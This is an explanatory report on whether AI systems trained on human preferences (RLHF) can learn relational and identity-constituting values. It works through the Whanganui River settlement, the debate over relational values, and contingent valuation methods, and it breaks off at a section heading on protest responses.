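# Can AI Systems Learn Relational and Identity-Constituting Values from Human Preferences?

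## What are relational and identity-constituting values?

Relational values are the values that meaningful relationships with places, people or other living beings have beyond their usefulness. A value is identity-constituting when it is part of who a person or community is, so that giving it up would change them and not just leave them worse off. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has both kinds of value.

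The Whanganui River in New Zealand runs 290 kilometres from Mount Tongariro to the Tasman Sea. The Māori tribes of the river, Whanganui Iwi, hold that they and the river are inseparable. They have a saying that translates as "I am the River and the River is me". In March 2017, Parliament wrote the saying into law in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, recognised the river as "an indivisible and living whole", and gave it the rights and duties of a legal person. The iwi and the Crown (the state) each nominate one of the two people who act in the river's name.

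The Act settled an old grievance. *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, from Te Tari Whakatau, the government's office for Treaty settlements, recounts that most of the iwi's eel weirs had gone by 1891, after the Crown began clearing the river for steamers. A 1903 statute gave the Crown the beds of all navigable rivers. The iwi fought for the riverbed in the courts from 1938 to 1962, and lost. In the Act, the Crown acknowledges that English law required the iwi to claim title to the riverbed rather than to the river as a whole. Several courts did find that the iwi had held the bed in 1840 under their own customs, but the iwi would not have chosen to frame the case around the bed alone.

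The settlement also included 81 million New Zealand dollars in redress and a fund of 30 million for the river's health. The 81 million was to make amends for the Crown's breaches of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, and the iwi did not hand over the river in return. The Crown's parts of the riverbed went to the river itself, as a legal person, while private property rights and rights to the water stayed as they were. In the same Act, the Crown lists what the river has contributed to the country, including tourism, gravel and electricity, so the statute contains two quite different accounts of why a river matters.

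### From ecosystem services to a third class of value

The list of contributions reflects an approach that has dominated environmental policy since the early 2000s, when the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study, popularized the term "ecosystem services" worldwide. In this approach, nature supplies benefits to people, such as clean water, timber, flood protection and recreation. Its value is instrumental, meaning that it is valued as a means to an end, and in principle a substitute could serve the same end. If a treatment plant cleans the water as well as a wetland did, nobody has lost anything in terms of clean water. Conservationists who disliked this reasoning mostly appealed to intrinsic value, the value nature has for its own sake.

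The assessment also had a category for cultural services, but it never fitted. Klain, Olmsted and colleagues (2017), in *Relational values resonate broadly and differently than intrinsic or instrumental values*, attribute this partly to the fact that cultural values often do not allow substitution, which instrumental values allow by definition. For example, another river with as many eels could not replace the Whanganui for the iwi. Intrinsic value does not capture what the iwi say either, because most accounts of it deliberately exclude human relationships.

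Chan, Balvanera and colleagues (2016) proposed relational values to fill this gap. They argued that few people decide what to do only by asking what satisfies their preferences or what has worth in itself. People also ask whether they are relating to nature and to one another in a fitting way, and what habits make for a good life. The paper defines relational values as "preferences, principles, and virtues associated with relationships". These values derive from relationships with things and responsibilities to them, rather than being present in the things themselves. Chan and colleagues found precedents in Aristotle, feminist care ethics, Confucian thought and the South African idea of Ubuntu.

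That definition includes preferences, so Chan and colleagues did not set relational values against preferences as such. They claimed that one can question a person's or a society's preferences by asking whether they are consistent with justice, care, virtue or reciprocity.

The term spread quickly, and people used it loosely. In *Why nature matters*, Himes, Muraca and colleagues (2023) reviewed how researchers use all three terms, as part of an assessment for IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity. They coded 239 papers, 34% of which dealt with relational values. They identified a core meaning, which is the value of relationships that matter to people as more than a means to an end and that often run both ways. These relationships may be with nature itself or between people whom nature connects. The reviewers found six uses of the term that share this core meaning.

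- The broadest, present in most of the papers on the subject, covers desirable, just and reciprocal relationships of any kind with nature or through it.
- Some authors mean relationships that are part of an individual or cultural identity. The Whanganui saying is the review's own example.
- Others mean relationships that make up a good life, as opposed to merely helping one along.
- A fourth use concerns sense of place and sacred landscapes, from civic pride in Chattanooga to the sanctuaries of Andean peoples.
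- A fifth concerns care and responsibility. Karuk fishers in northern California, for instance, manage their fishery through ceremony so that enough fish escape the catch.
- The last concerns nature as a bond between people, as when farming a particular piece of land ties one generation to the next.

The review draws on a skewed sample of scholarship. Himes and colleagues searched only in English, and more than a quarter of the lead authors worked in the United States. They found so little work rooted in Indigenous knowledge that they brought in other experts to correct for it. The review also describes how scholars discuss values, which is not quite the same as how people value things.

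### What sets such a value apart

Himes and colleagues use the everyday example of friendship, which matters because of the relationship and loses its meaning once it is reduced to a means. Suppose Ana and Ben have been friends for twenty years. At least three different things are true of what Ben is to Ana, and they are easy to confuse.

One is that Ben has no substitute. If Ana were offered a new companion who was just as funny and loyal, she might gain a friend, but she would not get Ben back. Irreplaceability alone does not prove much, though. In *Against Relational Value* (2022), the philosopher Simon James points out that writing his paper was the only possible means to finishing it, but was still a means. The test is whether an equally good substitute would do if there were one, and for Ana it would not.

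Ben is also part of who Ana is. He is in her jokes, her politics and her memory of her twenties. James gives a weightier example, Oak Flat in Arizona, where a mining company plans to extract copper by a method that would leave a crater about two miles wide. Wendsler Nosie, a former chairman of the San Carlos Apache Tribe, calls the place "part of our identity as a people". On James's reading, Oak Flat is itself a piece of Apache identity, rather than a means to an identity that some other place could have supplied. A value can have this feature even when substitutes are acceptable. For example, a nurse may regard nursing as who she is and still be happy to do it in any hospital.

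Finally, the friendship depends on Ana's reasons. If Ben learns that she kept up her visits because she hoped to inherit his flat, he will conclude that the friendship lacked the value he thought it had, even though she made every visit and sent every birthday present. Reasons matter for places too. Himes and colleagues describe groves of wild fruit trees that one community values for food and shade and also as a place to gather. The trees are the same in both cases, so only people's reasons for caring about them distinguish the instrumental value from the relational one.

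### Do people draw these distinctions?

Klain and colleagues, several of whom had signed the 2016 proposal, were among the first to test the idea in a survey. They wrote statements meant to express relational values, such as that plants and animals are like "kin", or that some landscapes say something about "who we are as a community". Three groups rated the statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement): 400 online respondents in coastal New England, 253 farmers in Costa Rica and 260 tourists waiting to fly home from there. The average rating was 4.0 overall and 4.4 among the farmers. People who agreed with one relational statement also tended to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.80, and researchers usually treat 0.7 as good.

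The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this. Klain and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and the relational statements formed their own group. But the only other statements in that analysis came from the New Ecological Paradigm, a standard questionnaire about ecological beliefs, such as whether humans are abusing the environment. Klain and colleagues left out the instrumental and intrinsic statements because there were too few of them. The result therefore separates relational values from general environmental concern, but not from instrumental and intrinsic values, the two classes the theory contrasts them with. Moreover, in the New England and tourist samples, the statement with the highest agreement was an instrumental one about clean air and water.

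James also objects to the wording of some items. One "relational" item links the natural environment to the health of the respondent's family, which could equally be an instrumental value. Another, about caring for wild places one may never see, could express intrinsic value. In *Exploring the Construct of Relational Values*, Kleespies and Dierkes (2020) gave slightly adapted items to German students, 350 in one study and 878 in another. They found three clusters (care, community and connection), whereas Klain and colleagues had found one. The items also overlapped with an older psychological measure of how connected people feel to nature.

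*An examination of how six reasons for valuing nature are endorsed* (Gainsburg, Roy and Cunningham, 2023) analyses a much larger survey, in which 12,000 people in 12 countries rated six reasons for valuing nature: its intrinsic value, its economic value, health, wellbeing, moral conviction and identity. The last two stand in for relational values. Respondents rated health highest, identity third from last and moral conviction last. Ratings of identity varied more between countries than those of any other reason, with Indonesians placing it first of the six and Americans fifth.

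Yet the moral and identity reasons best predicted what people said they did. The six reasons together explained only about 8% of the variation between people in activism, such as signing petitions or volunteering, and the moral and identity reasons accounted for about three quarters of that. For consumer habits such as recycling, the six reasons explained 13%. The behaviour was self-reported, each reason was measured with a single question, and correlations cannot show that the reasons caused the behaviour. In Indonesia, identity was among the weaker predictors. The six items also did not fall into the three theoretical classes, since intrinsic value grouped with health and wellbeing.

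Together, the surveys provide decent evidence that people recognise these values in themselves, but only weak evidence that they think of them as a separate category. The 12-country result also shows that the number of people who endorse a reason is a poor guide to how closely that reason correlates with their behaviour.

### Is it a separate class at all?

Some philosophers think the category is a mistake. Bryan Norton, who co-wrote the 2016 proposal, argued with Daniel Sanbeg in 2021 that all environmental values are relational, so relational values can't be a third class alongside instrumental and intrinsic ones. Luque-Lora, in *The Trouble with Relational Values* (2023), reached a similar view through fieldwork in Wallmapu, the Mapuche country in Chile. The ways people there value the land instrumentally or intrinsically already involve relationships, he argues, and advocates of the new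 class have had to play this down to make it look distinct. Baard (2024), in *'Relational Values' is Neither a Necessary nor Justified Ethical Concept*, finds the category redundant on present evidence. The ecologist John Piccolo worries instead that talk of relationships will make us stop recognizing an objective good in nature.

James's argument is the most useful one here because he concedes that some values are neither instrumental nor intrinsic, and that Oak Flat has such a value for the Apache. But he objects to calling these values "relational". A hammer's usefulness also depends on its relation to the nail, so the word doesn't distinguish these values from instrumental ones. He thinks philosophers already have a better term, constitutive value, for what something is worth as part of a valuable whole. He also complains that nobody has settled whether relational value belongs to the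 place or to the relationship between the place and the people.

Deplazes-Zemp and Chapman (2021), who defend the category in *The ABCs of Relational Values*, accept that it shares features with both instrumental and intrinsic value: people appreciate the thing because a relationship with it helps them flourish, and they also esteem the thing itself. This plausibly describes friendship, but it concedes that relational values are not cleanly separate from the other two classes. The labels are also applied inconsistently. In the Whanganui settlement, New Zealand's legislators listed "I am the River and the River is me" under "intrinsic values", while Himes and colleagues cite it as a model of a relational value.

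The critics are probably right that "relational" is a poor name for a sharply defined category, but this matters much less than the intensity of the dispute suggests. James's "constitutive value" is close to what this report calls identity-constituting value, and none of the critics' arguments shows that Oak Flat has a substitute or that Ana's reasons make no difference to Ben. We can ask whether a method captures irreplaceability or the importance of another person's reasons before we decide how many classes of value there are.

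### Preferences, prices and reward models

The methods in question come from economics and AI, and both start from preferences. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, such as a free-flowing river above a cheaper electricity bill. It is a stated preference if someone gives it in answer to a question, and a revealed preference if an observer infers it from what she does. Most economists now use "utility" to mean a representation of such rankings as numbers, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. It need not measure pleasure or any other feeling. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to express what they prefer or value, such as a vote, an auction or a long interview.

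Environmental economists often measure preferences in money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to lose it. In contingent valuation, researchers survey people about things without a market price, asking about these sums or how they would vote at a given cost. Critics have attacked the method for decades, and *Building on Spash's critiques of monetary valuation to suggest ways forward* (Gould, Himes and colleagues, 2024) connects their criticism to research on relational values.

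Developers of AI assistants also elicit preferences, but not in terms of money. They show annotators, who are usually paid, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

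When a court could hear only a claim to the riverbed, that was the claim people brought. Similarly, an annotator who can only pick the better of two answers can give only a ranking. A ranking on its own does not show whether the annotator would have accepted a substitute, whether the choice touched on who they are, or why they made it. Perhaps a system could work these things out from enough rankings over enough different cases. Can an AI system learn relational and identity-constituting values from human preferences, or does it need to ask people in some other way?

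## How do surveys put a price on nature, and how do they fail?

Contingent valuation uses surveys to value losses that leave no trace in any market. After an oil spill, a court can multiply the missing catch by the price of fish and compare hotels' takings with those of a normal season. But a woman in Ohio who never meant to visit Alaska spends the same after a spill there as before, even if she feels that she has lost something. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, call this a loss of "passive-use" value and note that it leaves no "behavioral trails", so economists who want to count it have to ask people about it.

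### How a survey works

A serious survey is long. Carson (2012) describes one in *Contingent Valuation* with a 39-page questionnaire, 14 pages of maps and photographs, and 10 pages of cards and figures. He contrasts this with the popular image of a researcher stopping people in a shopping mall to ask what they would pay to save a sea otter.

The interviewer begins by describing a problem such as a polluted river, what the government proposes to do about it, and what would be different afterwards. Researchers test the wording beforehand in focus groups and pilot studies, because people without a high school degree have to be able to follow it, and the plan has to seem workable.

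The survey then specifies a means of payment, usually a tax or an addition to utility bills that every household would have to pay if the plan went ahead. A voluntary donation would not work, because a respondent who wants a clean river could promise money and then leave others to pay. Arrow and colleagues also wanted interviewers to remind people, just before the main question, that comparable natural resources exist elsewhere. Someone who considers the river irreplaceable may well hear that reminder as a misunderstanding.

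The interviewer then names a cost, such as $50 a year, and asks the respondent whether she would vote for or against the plan. Many earlier surveys asked for the largest amount a person would pay, but Arrow and colleagues distrusted that question. People rarely have to put a dollar value on a public good, so trivial details of the description can sway them, and they can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. Voting on a plan with a stated cost is more familiar. Researchers randomly assign each respondent one of several costs.

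Finally, the interviewer asks why the respondent voted as she did, and whether she believed what she had heard. Researchers sort the reasons into types, such as "it's worth it" or "the oil companies should pay". These reasons help show whether the votes are credible, but they are not part of the price. Arrow and colleagues would judge a survey unreliable if respondents did not explain their votes by the cost or the value of the programme. A vote cast out of duty, or because the river is part of who someone is, does not clearly pass that test.

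### From votes to dollars

To turn votes into a price, economists assume that each household compares life with the plan and the bill to life without either. Let *a* stand for how attractive the plan would be if it were free, *b* for how much each extra dollar puts people off, and *t* for the cost. The plan's net appeal is then *a* − *bt*, plus a random term for everything about the household that the researcher cannot see. If that term follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the share of people who vote yes is

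P(yes at cost *t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *bt*)))

This is the logit model. Researchers choose the *a* and *b* that best fit the votes. Suppose they find *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.02.

| Cost per household | *a* − *bt* | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 88% |
| $50 | 1 | 73% |
| $100 | 0 | 50% |
| $200 | −2 | 12% |

The median willingness to pay (WTP) is the cost at which half the households vote yes. At that cost *a* − *bt* is zero, so the median is *a*/*b*, or $100. The mean is also $100 in this version of the model, because the curve is symmetric. For a country with 100 million households, the plan would be worth $10 billion.

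If people voted the same way at every cost, *b* would be zero and *a*/*b* would have no finite value. The model can therefore represent any strength of feeling that a large enough bill would overcome. If only one respondent in twenty would vote yes no matter the cost, the curve will not distinguish these respondents from people whose price was above the highest cost in the survey.

### Total economic value

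Economists recognise that people may pay for things they do not use. They call the sum of a good's values to people its total economic value, and divide it by motive. *Economic valuation of a holistic rewilding approach in multifunctional landscapes* (Massenberg, 2025) used a list of such motives in a survey about restoring the Oder Delta in north-eastern Germany. Some respondents might want a wilder landscape for their own relaxation (direct use value) or to preserve genetic diversity for possible later use (option value). Others might want it so that other people can enjoy it (altruistic value), so that future generations inherit it (bequest value), or simply so that the plants and animals there are healthy (existence value).

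Economists account for people like the woman in Ohio with two categories, existence value and bequest value, so critics are wrong to say that economics recognises only use. These categories sort people's motives for paying, but the estimate adds up the payments whatever the motive. If one person would pay €50 to protect a landscape for her weekend walks and another would pay €50 to protect it for her grandchildren, the landscape is worth €100 to the two of them. Existence value shows that someone would pay for a bay she will never see, but not whether she would be just as satisfied with a different bay.

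Massenberg also asked whether people supported restoration because the landscape helped them feel at home, or because it was part of local culture and identity. Massenberg classed these two items as "relational values", outside total economic value.

### The Exxon Valdez and the NOAA panel

Billions of dollars came to depend on passive-use value in March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska. *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012) reports that the ship released over 250,000 barrels of crude oil and polluted 1,300 miles of shoreline. Also in 1989, a federal appeals court upheld including passive-use losses in claims for environmental damage if the public bodies making the claims could measure those losses reliably.

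In a contingent valuation study paid for by the state of Alaska, Carson and five co-authors estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. Jerry Hausman and two other economists put the loss from cancelled recreation in the Sound at $4 million. On these figures, passive use was worth 750 times as much as recreation. Exxon settled for about $3 billion, including some $2 billion it spent on response and restoration, so no court had to rule on the method.

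Exxon then held a conference to present research it had sponsored, all of it concluding that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for future oil spill claims, appointed a panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Besides the referendum format, the panel recommended random sampling, in-person interviews, a "no-answer" option and asking about WTP rather than willingness to accept (WTA). It placed the burden of proof on the survey's designers. Arrow and colleagues concluded that surveys that followed the guidelines would produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process".

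The panel was more worried than this verdict suggests. It expected surveys to overstate what people would pay, and nobody could check a passive-use value against behaviour. The panel therefore insisted that answers at least be consistent with one another, and the most damaging evidence against the surveys was that answers were often inconsistent.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

If people report what a good is worth to them, they should normally report a higher value for more of it. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, a reprint of a 1992 monograph. Shoppers at a mall filled in a questionnaire about how much they would pay for measures to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group read that the measures would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average amount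 people were willing to pay was about the same in all three groups.

Daniel Kahneman had similarly reported in 1986 that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than the lakes in one region. In 1992, Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that respondents were buying moral satisfaction by offering a sum that felt right for a good cause, however large or small the cause was. Arrow and colleagues compared this with charity, where most people give nothing to most causes but at least $10 or $20 to the ones they support.

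Defenders of the method replied that the bird study's questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which made the three programmes sound almost the same. Michael Hanemann repeated the study in the same mall with losses of 1% and 10%, and found a sizeable, statistically significant difference. In a 1997 review, Carson counted 30 experiments in which separate groups gave higher values for more of a good. Two of them, on DDT deposits off Los Angeles and on the Kakadu conservation zone in Australia, used large, careful surveys about places that respondents valued mainly for passive use. In both, respondents valued the larger good nearly twice as much as the smaller one.

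So insensitivity to scope is not inevitable. But these tests are easy to pass, because they require only that people offer to pay more for a larger good, not that they offer enough more. Hausman prefers an adding-up test. Researchers ask what people would pay for one bay, for a second bay if the first were already secured, and for both together. The first two amounts should add up to the third. In a 2015 study of river and lake quality, William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train found that the amounts did not add up. Whitehead, in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, reanalysed their data and found no significant discrepancy in two of three further estimates. They replied with a list of alleged errors in his work, and Whitehead (2024) conceded one and rejected the other eleven. Carson adds that the test requires a lot of imagination, and that students failed it even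 when the goods were coffee and pizza.

Measurement error partly explains the result in the bird study, since the percentages undercut the numbers. But we would also expect this result if people were expressing an attitude. Someone who thinks it is wrong to let birds die in oil does not think it a hundred times more wrong when there are a hundred times more birds. Carson himself suggests that researchers might take respondents seriously when their answers imply that the scope of a good does not matter to them. None of this shows a relationship, though, since the shoppers had no particular tie to those ponds.

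If people value a place because of their relationship with it, they should care a great deal about which place it is and less about how much of it there is. A 2023 survey of households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins comes close to testing this. Alexander and Kling (2026) report the human results in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, for which they gave the same survey to language models. On average, people would pay $316 a year to raise the water quality of their own watershed by one level on a six-level scale, and $165 for the same improvement in a watershed elsewhere. They would pay $300 for the same improvement across the whole study region, which included their own watershed and was many times larger.

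These respondents seem to have answered with care, since they would pay $492 to bring their own watershed up to a high standard but $217 for a lower standard. They cared how clean the water would be and whether it was theirs, but adding all the other water in the region made no difference to what they would pay. The comparison is rough because home watersheds vary in size. The result could reflect attachment to a home river, but it could also reflect that people swim and fish close to home, and the amounts alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

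### Paying to keep, being paid to lose

A survey that asks what people would pay to prevent a spill treats the clean sea as something they don't yet own. Arrow and colleagues accepted that the correct measure for damage already done is willingness to accept compensation (WTA). They still recommended willingness to pay (WTP), because it gives lower figures and because they feared that people would name unrealistic sums as compensation. Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, objected that WTA is normally far larger than WTP, so using WTP in its place biases policy. In *Making the Sale on Contingent Valuation*, the legal scholar Sameer Doshi makes a similar complaint about damages cases.

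Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard economic theory predicts a large gap between the two measures for public goods, though critics often cite the gap as a sign that the survey answers are unreliable. The gap is wider when the good is harder to replace with things money can buy, and it also depends on how strongly the good's value rises with income.

As a toy example, suppose a household's well-being is W = 1/(1/*m* + *d*), where *m* is its yearly income and *d* is the damage to a river. While the river is healthy, *d* is zero and W equals *m*. Once the river is damaged, W stays below 1/*d* however rich the household becomes, because nothing it can buy replaces what it has lost.

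Suppose a household has an income of $60,000 and the damage is 1/120,000 (the dollar amounts in this example are unrealistically large to keep the arithmetic simple). The damage would reduce W from 60,000 to 40,000. The household would pay up to $20,000 to prevent it, since an income of $40,000 and a healthy river also give a W of 40,000. To accept the damage, it would need an extra $60,000, because it takes an income of $120,000 to bring W back to 60,000. If the damage doubles, WTP rises to $30,000, but no finite sum is enough compensation.

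A household's WTP is limited by what it has, but its WTA has no limit. If the household could buy an equally good river for $500, it would not pay more than $500 to protect the old one, and $500 would make up for losing it. Irreplaceability, the first of the features that set Ben's friendship apart, therefore shows up in economic data, but mainly in WTA.

In a 2002 meta-analysis that Carson cites, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found similar gaps in surveys and in market-based tests, so the gap cannot be just a fault of surveys. We would expect a gap if people valued a place as irreplaceable, but a gap doesn't prove that they have a relationship with it. Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, predicts a gap for ordinary possessions too.

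However, asking only about WTP can hide whether a person would accept any price for a loss. In the toy example, $20,000 and $30,000 look like two points on the same scale, even though one household has a price for its loss and the other has none. The panel had a practical reason for this choice, since an interviewer cannot easily tell a sincere "no amount would be enough" from a bluff, but leaving out the question doesn't help to distinguish them.

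### Votes that cost nothing

The third complaint is that people answering a survey don't have to pay what they say they would. In 1991, John Duffield and David Patterson asked one sample of people what they would give to the Montana Nature Conservancy to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. They invited a similar sample to actually give. More people replied, and more offered money, when the offer was hypothetical, but among those who offered money, the amounts were similar. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled many experiments comparing hypothetical and actual payments. In the median comparison, hypothetical WTP was 1.35 times the amount people paid, although a few studies found far larger ratios.

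Carson doubts that these experiments are good evidence about well-designed surveys. If a charity asks whether you might donate, you have a reason to say yes whether or not you would give, because your answer encourages the charity to start a campaign that other people may fund. And if an experimenter keeps repeating that nothing depends on your answer, you have no reason to think hard about it. In 2007, Carson and Theodore Groves worked out when respondents do best by answering truthfully. Respondents have to believe that their answers might influence the government and that the government could make them pay. They also have to face a single take-it-or-leave-it choice that does not affect later offers.

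Suppose the river plan is worth $80 to a household. If the stated cost is $50, voting yes slightly raises the chance of getting the plan for less than it is worth to the household. If the cost is $120, a yes vote raises the chance of overpaying, so the household is better off voting no. In both cases its best choice is to vote truthfully. Researchers call a survey consequential when votes can affect the outcome in this way.

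Carson and colleagues also compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as what people spend on travel to a lake or how much more they pay for a house in a pleasant area. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey values were on average 0.89 times the behavioural ones. Carson warns that published results cluster around two outcomes, close agreement and huge overstatement, which suggests that researchers pick results to suit their side. These comparisons also involve places and amenities that people use. A handful of American surveys that closely matched the wording of a real ballot proposition come closest to testing passive use. They predicted the vote quite well, but the propositions mixed use and passive use.

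Of the three failures, this one looks most like an ordinary measurement error, and good design seems to reduce it. The Montana result does suggest that some people say yes when they don't have to pay in order to signal approval, which is an attitude. A relationship would not explain the pattern, because people who feel bound to a river should be among those most willing to actually pay.

### Some number or no number

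In 1994, Diamond and Hausman's *Contingent Valuation* asked whether some number is better than no number. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published three more papers on the question in 2012. In one of them, *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman answered that no number is still better. He argued that two decades of research had solved none of the three problems, and that respondents often have no stable preferences to report and invent their answers "on the fly". He would give the surveys "zero weight" in public decisions and rely instead on legislators, or on experts who work out what it would cost to restore the damaged habitat.

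Carson replied that leaving out a value usually means counting it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. He also objected to relying on restoration costs, writing that the experts' method, taken to the extreme, would let someone destroy every wetland in San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska. Kling and colleagues offered criteria for judging the surveys but left the verdict to the reader. Economists in this field usually ask whether a survey describes the choice clearly, whether the answers agree with other measures, and whether they change with cost, scope and income as theory predicts.

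Both of the main opponents had worked with interested parties. Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment after the Exxon Valdez spill, and Hausman edited the volume of research that Exxon had sponsored. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Carson's earlier review of scope tests, says that Hausman and Kahneman testified to the NOAA panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies.

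Carson is more convincing than Hausman on hypothetical bias and on the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Hausman's doubts about scope remain, because few of the defenders' tests check whether values rise by enough as the scope increases. But even if respondents invent their answers, as Hausman claims, they may still have something to report. A person can have a deep and stable attachment to a river but no stable dollar figure for it, simply because nobody has ever asked her for one. If the figure changes with the wording of the question, that is a reason to doubt the figure, but not necessarily the attachment.

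The usual criteria for judging survey answers can't distinguish confusion from a considered view, because they test whether the answers fit a model of buying goods. One of them, the scope test, checks whether people would pay more to protect more. A respondent who would pay the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 fails it, whether she was confused or meant her answer.

The method is still widely used, although the dispute over it continues. Carson wrote in 2012 that thousands of studies had been done in more than 130 countries, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has used them to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. *From Hopeless to Curious* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013), a reply to Hausman, claimed only that the debate was still open, and Whitehead was still arguing over the adding-up test in 2024. Alexander and Kling now recommend the economists' criteria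 to people who evaluate AI systems, but warn that meeting them shows that answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

Many researchers now use choice experiments, a close relative of contingent valuation. Massenberg asked 350 residents to choose twelve times between the Oder Delta as it is and two altered versions, with compulsory payments of up to €160 a year. The altered versions differed in features such as pesticide use and the presence of elk and bison, so Massenberg could put a price on each feature. The survey also recorded people's motives much more fully than the early studies did. But Massenberg excluded 37 of the 350 from the estimates as protesters. They had chosen the present landscape all twelve times and said this was because they distrusted the fund, doubted that paying would make the project happen, or did not think money was a suitable means.

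## Why do some respondents refuse to name a price?

The 37 people Massenberg left out of the Oder Delta estimates had given protest responses. A protest response, or protest bid, is an answer in which the respondent objects to a valuation question or its terms instead of reporting what the good is worth to them. It usually looks like a zero. If one man has no interest in eagles and another is appalled at being asked to price them, both may write down $0. An economist wants to count the first man's zero, but the second man's answer doesn't reveal what eagles are worth to him.

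Researchers therefore ask people who won't pay to give a reason, usually by picking from a list, and then decide which reasons count as protests. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, Zander, Ainsworth and colleagues (2014) asked 645 Australians whether they would pay a yearly sum into a fund for threatened birds. Of these, 353 would pay nothing, and the researchers sorted their reasons as follows.

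| Reason for paying nothing | People | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot afford it | 131 | True zero |
| Already gives to another cause | 112 | True zero |
| Would not give to any fund like this | 39 | Protest |
| Taxes already protect endangered birds | 21 | Protest |
| Already gives to a bird fund or helps birds in other ways | 21 | True zero |
| Another reason, or no answer | 29 | True zero |

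WTP depends on what a person can afford, so the first row is correct by the economists' definition. The fifth row is harder to defend, because these 21 people were already helping birds, but the analysis treated threatened birds as worth nothing to them. The analysis excluded the 60 protesters, yet 35% of those who actively rejected payment said both that they would not like to see a bird go extinct and that they felt a moral obligation to protect it.

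Protests are common. Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, pooled 254 samples from 157 studies. The average share of protests was about 18%, and the highest was 59%, according to Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*. Surveys that proposed an entrance fee drew more protests, but many other design features made no significant difference. Meyerhoff and Liebe also complained that most studies poorly reported how they identified and handled protesters, so the 18% is an average over different definitions.

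### What the protesters object to

Frey and Pirscher show how much the definition matters. They asked 1,335 Germans how much more they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers spared male chicks, gave pigs or chickens more room, or gave piglets pain relief during castration. Six eggs cost €1.32 at the time, and respondents would have paid an average of €0.97 more to spare the chicks.

Most researchers ask only the people who bid zero why they did so, but Frey and Pirscher collected reasons from almost everyone. If a protester is someone who bids zero on at least one question and gives a protest reason, 8.7% of the sample were protesters. If the reason alone is enough, 32.3% were. Nearly three quarters of the people who objected had therefore not bid zero on any question, so most researchers would not have learned of their objections.

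Among protesters who bid zero, the most common objection on the list was that animal welfare "is a moral question and cannot be regulated with money", which made up 20.8% of the reasons given. Another 13.5% were that the government should deal with the problem, and 10.1% were that the question was too difficult or that the respondent needed more information. About a quarter of the reasons were that the respondent wanted to show through their payment that animal welfare matters, which is not an objection. This was possible because someone could bid zero for the pigs and still pay for the chickens.

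Frey and Pirscher conclude that protests are not irrational and that moral reasons lie behind a large part of them. The first claim is well supported, since few protesters said they had guessed. On the second, about a fifth of the reasons were moral, plus some that people wrote in their own words. Many of those who wrote comments said instead that they would not pay for any single improvement but would gladly pay around €10 for a guarantee that the animals were treated well in every respect. They objected to how the researchers had divided up animal welfare.

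The protesters also weren't especially concerned about the environment. On a scale of environmental concern from 5 to 45, the zero-bid protesters averaged 37.2 and the wider group 35.2, compared with about 38 for everyone else. Frey and Pirscher also used a statistical method to sort people into five groups with similar answers. Of the two groups most likely to protest, one consisted mostly of men who ate meat often and scored low on altruism and environmental concern, and the other largely of altruistic students who cared about animal rights.

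The sample limits how far these percentages generalise. Frey and Pirscher recruited most respondents through a university mailing list, the average respondent was 32.5 years old, and more than half had a degree. They also excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans because the questions were about products these people don't buy. Excluding them is reasonable for a study of prices, but it probably removed many of the people most likely to say that an animal's suffering has no price.

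In other surveys the objections are mostly about who should pay. *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea* (Uehara, Tsuge and Ota, 2018) compared answers from 1998 and 2015 about three projects to restore a polluted coastal sea in Japan. Depending on the project, 19% to 26% of respondents protested in 1998 and 38% to 41% in 2015. The two samples were quite different, since the first survey was online and only 13% of people in Japan had internet access at the time.

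In 2015, more than half of the protesters who lived away from the coast said they supported the project but did not think they were personally responsible for funding it. Some added that the companies and municipalities that had caused the damage should pay. Distrust of the survey and lack of information each accounted for at most 4% of protests. Uehara and colleagues also counted as protesters people who opposed the project, some of whom doubted that it would work, but their responses could equally be considered genuine low valuations.

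A protest is therefore a poor measure of relational value. Someone who wants the polluter to pay may have no tie to the sea. Even the moral objection in the German survey does not imply a relationship, since a person who has had no contact with pigs can still think it wrong to put a price on a pig's pain. The Japanese answers did contain one trace of attachment. Some protesters who lived inland valued the projects but would rather have protected nature closer to home.

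### Dropping them, counting them as zero, or guessing

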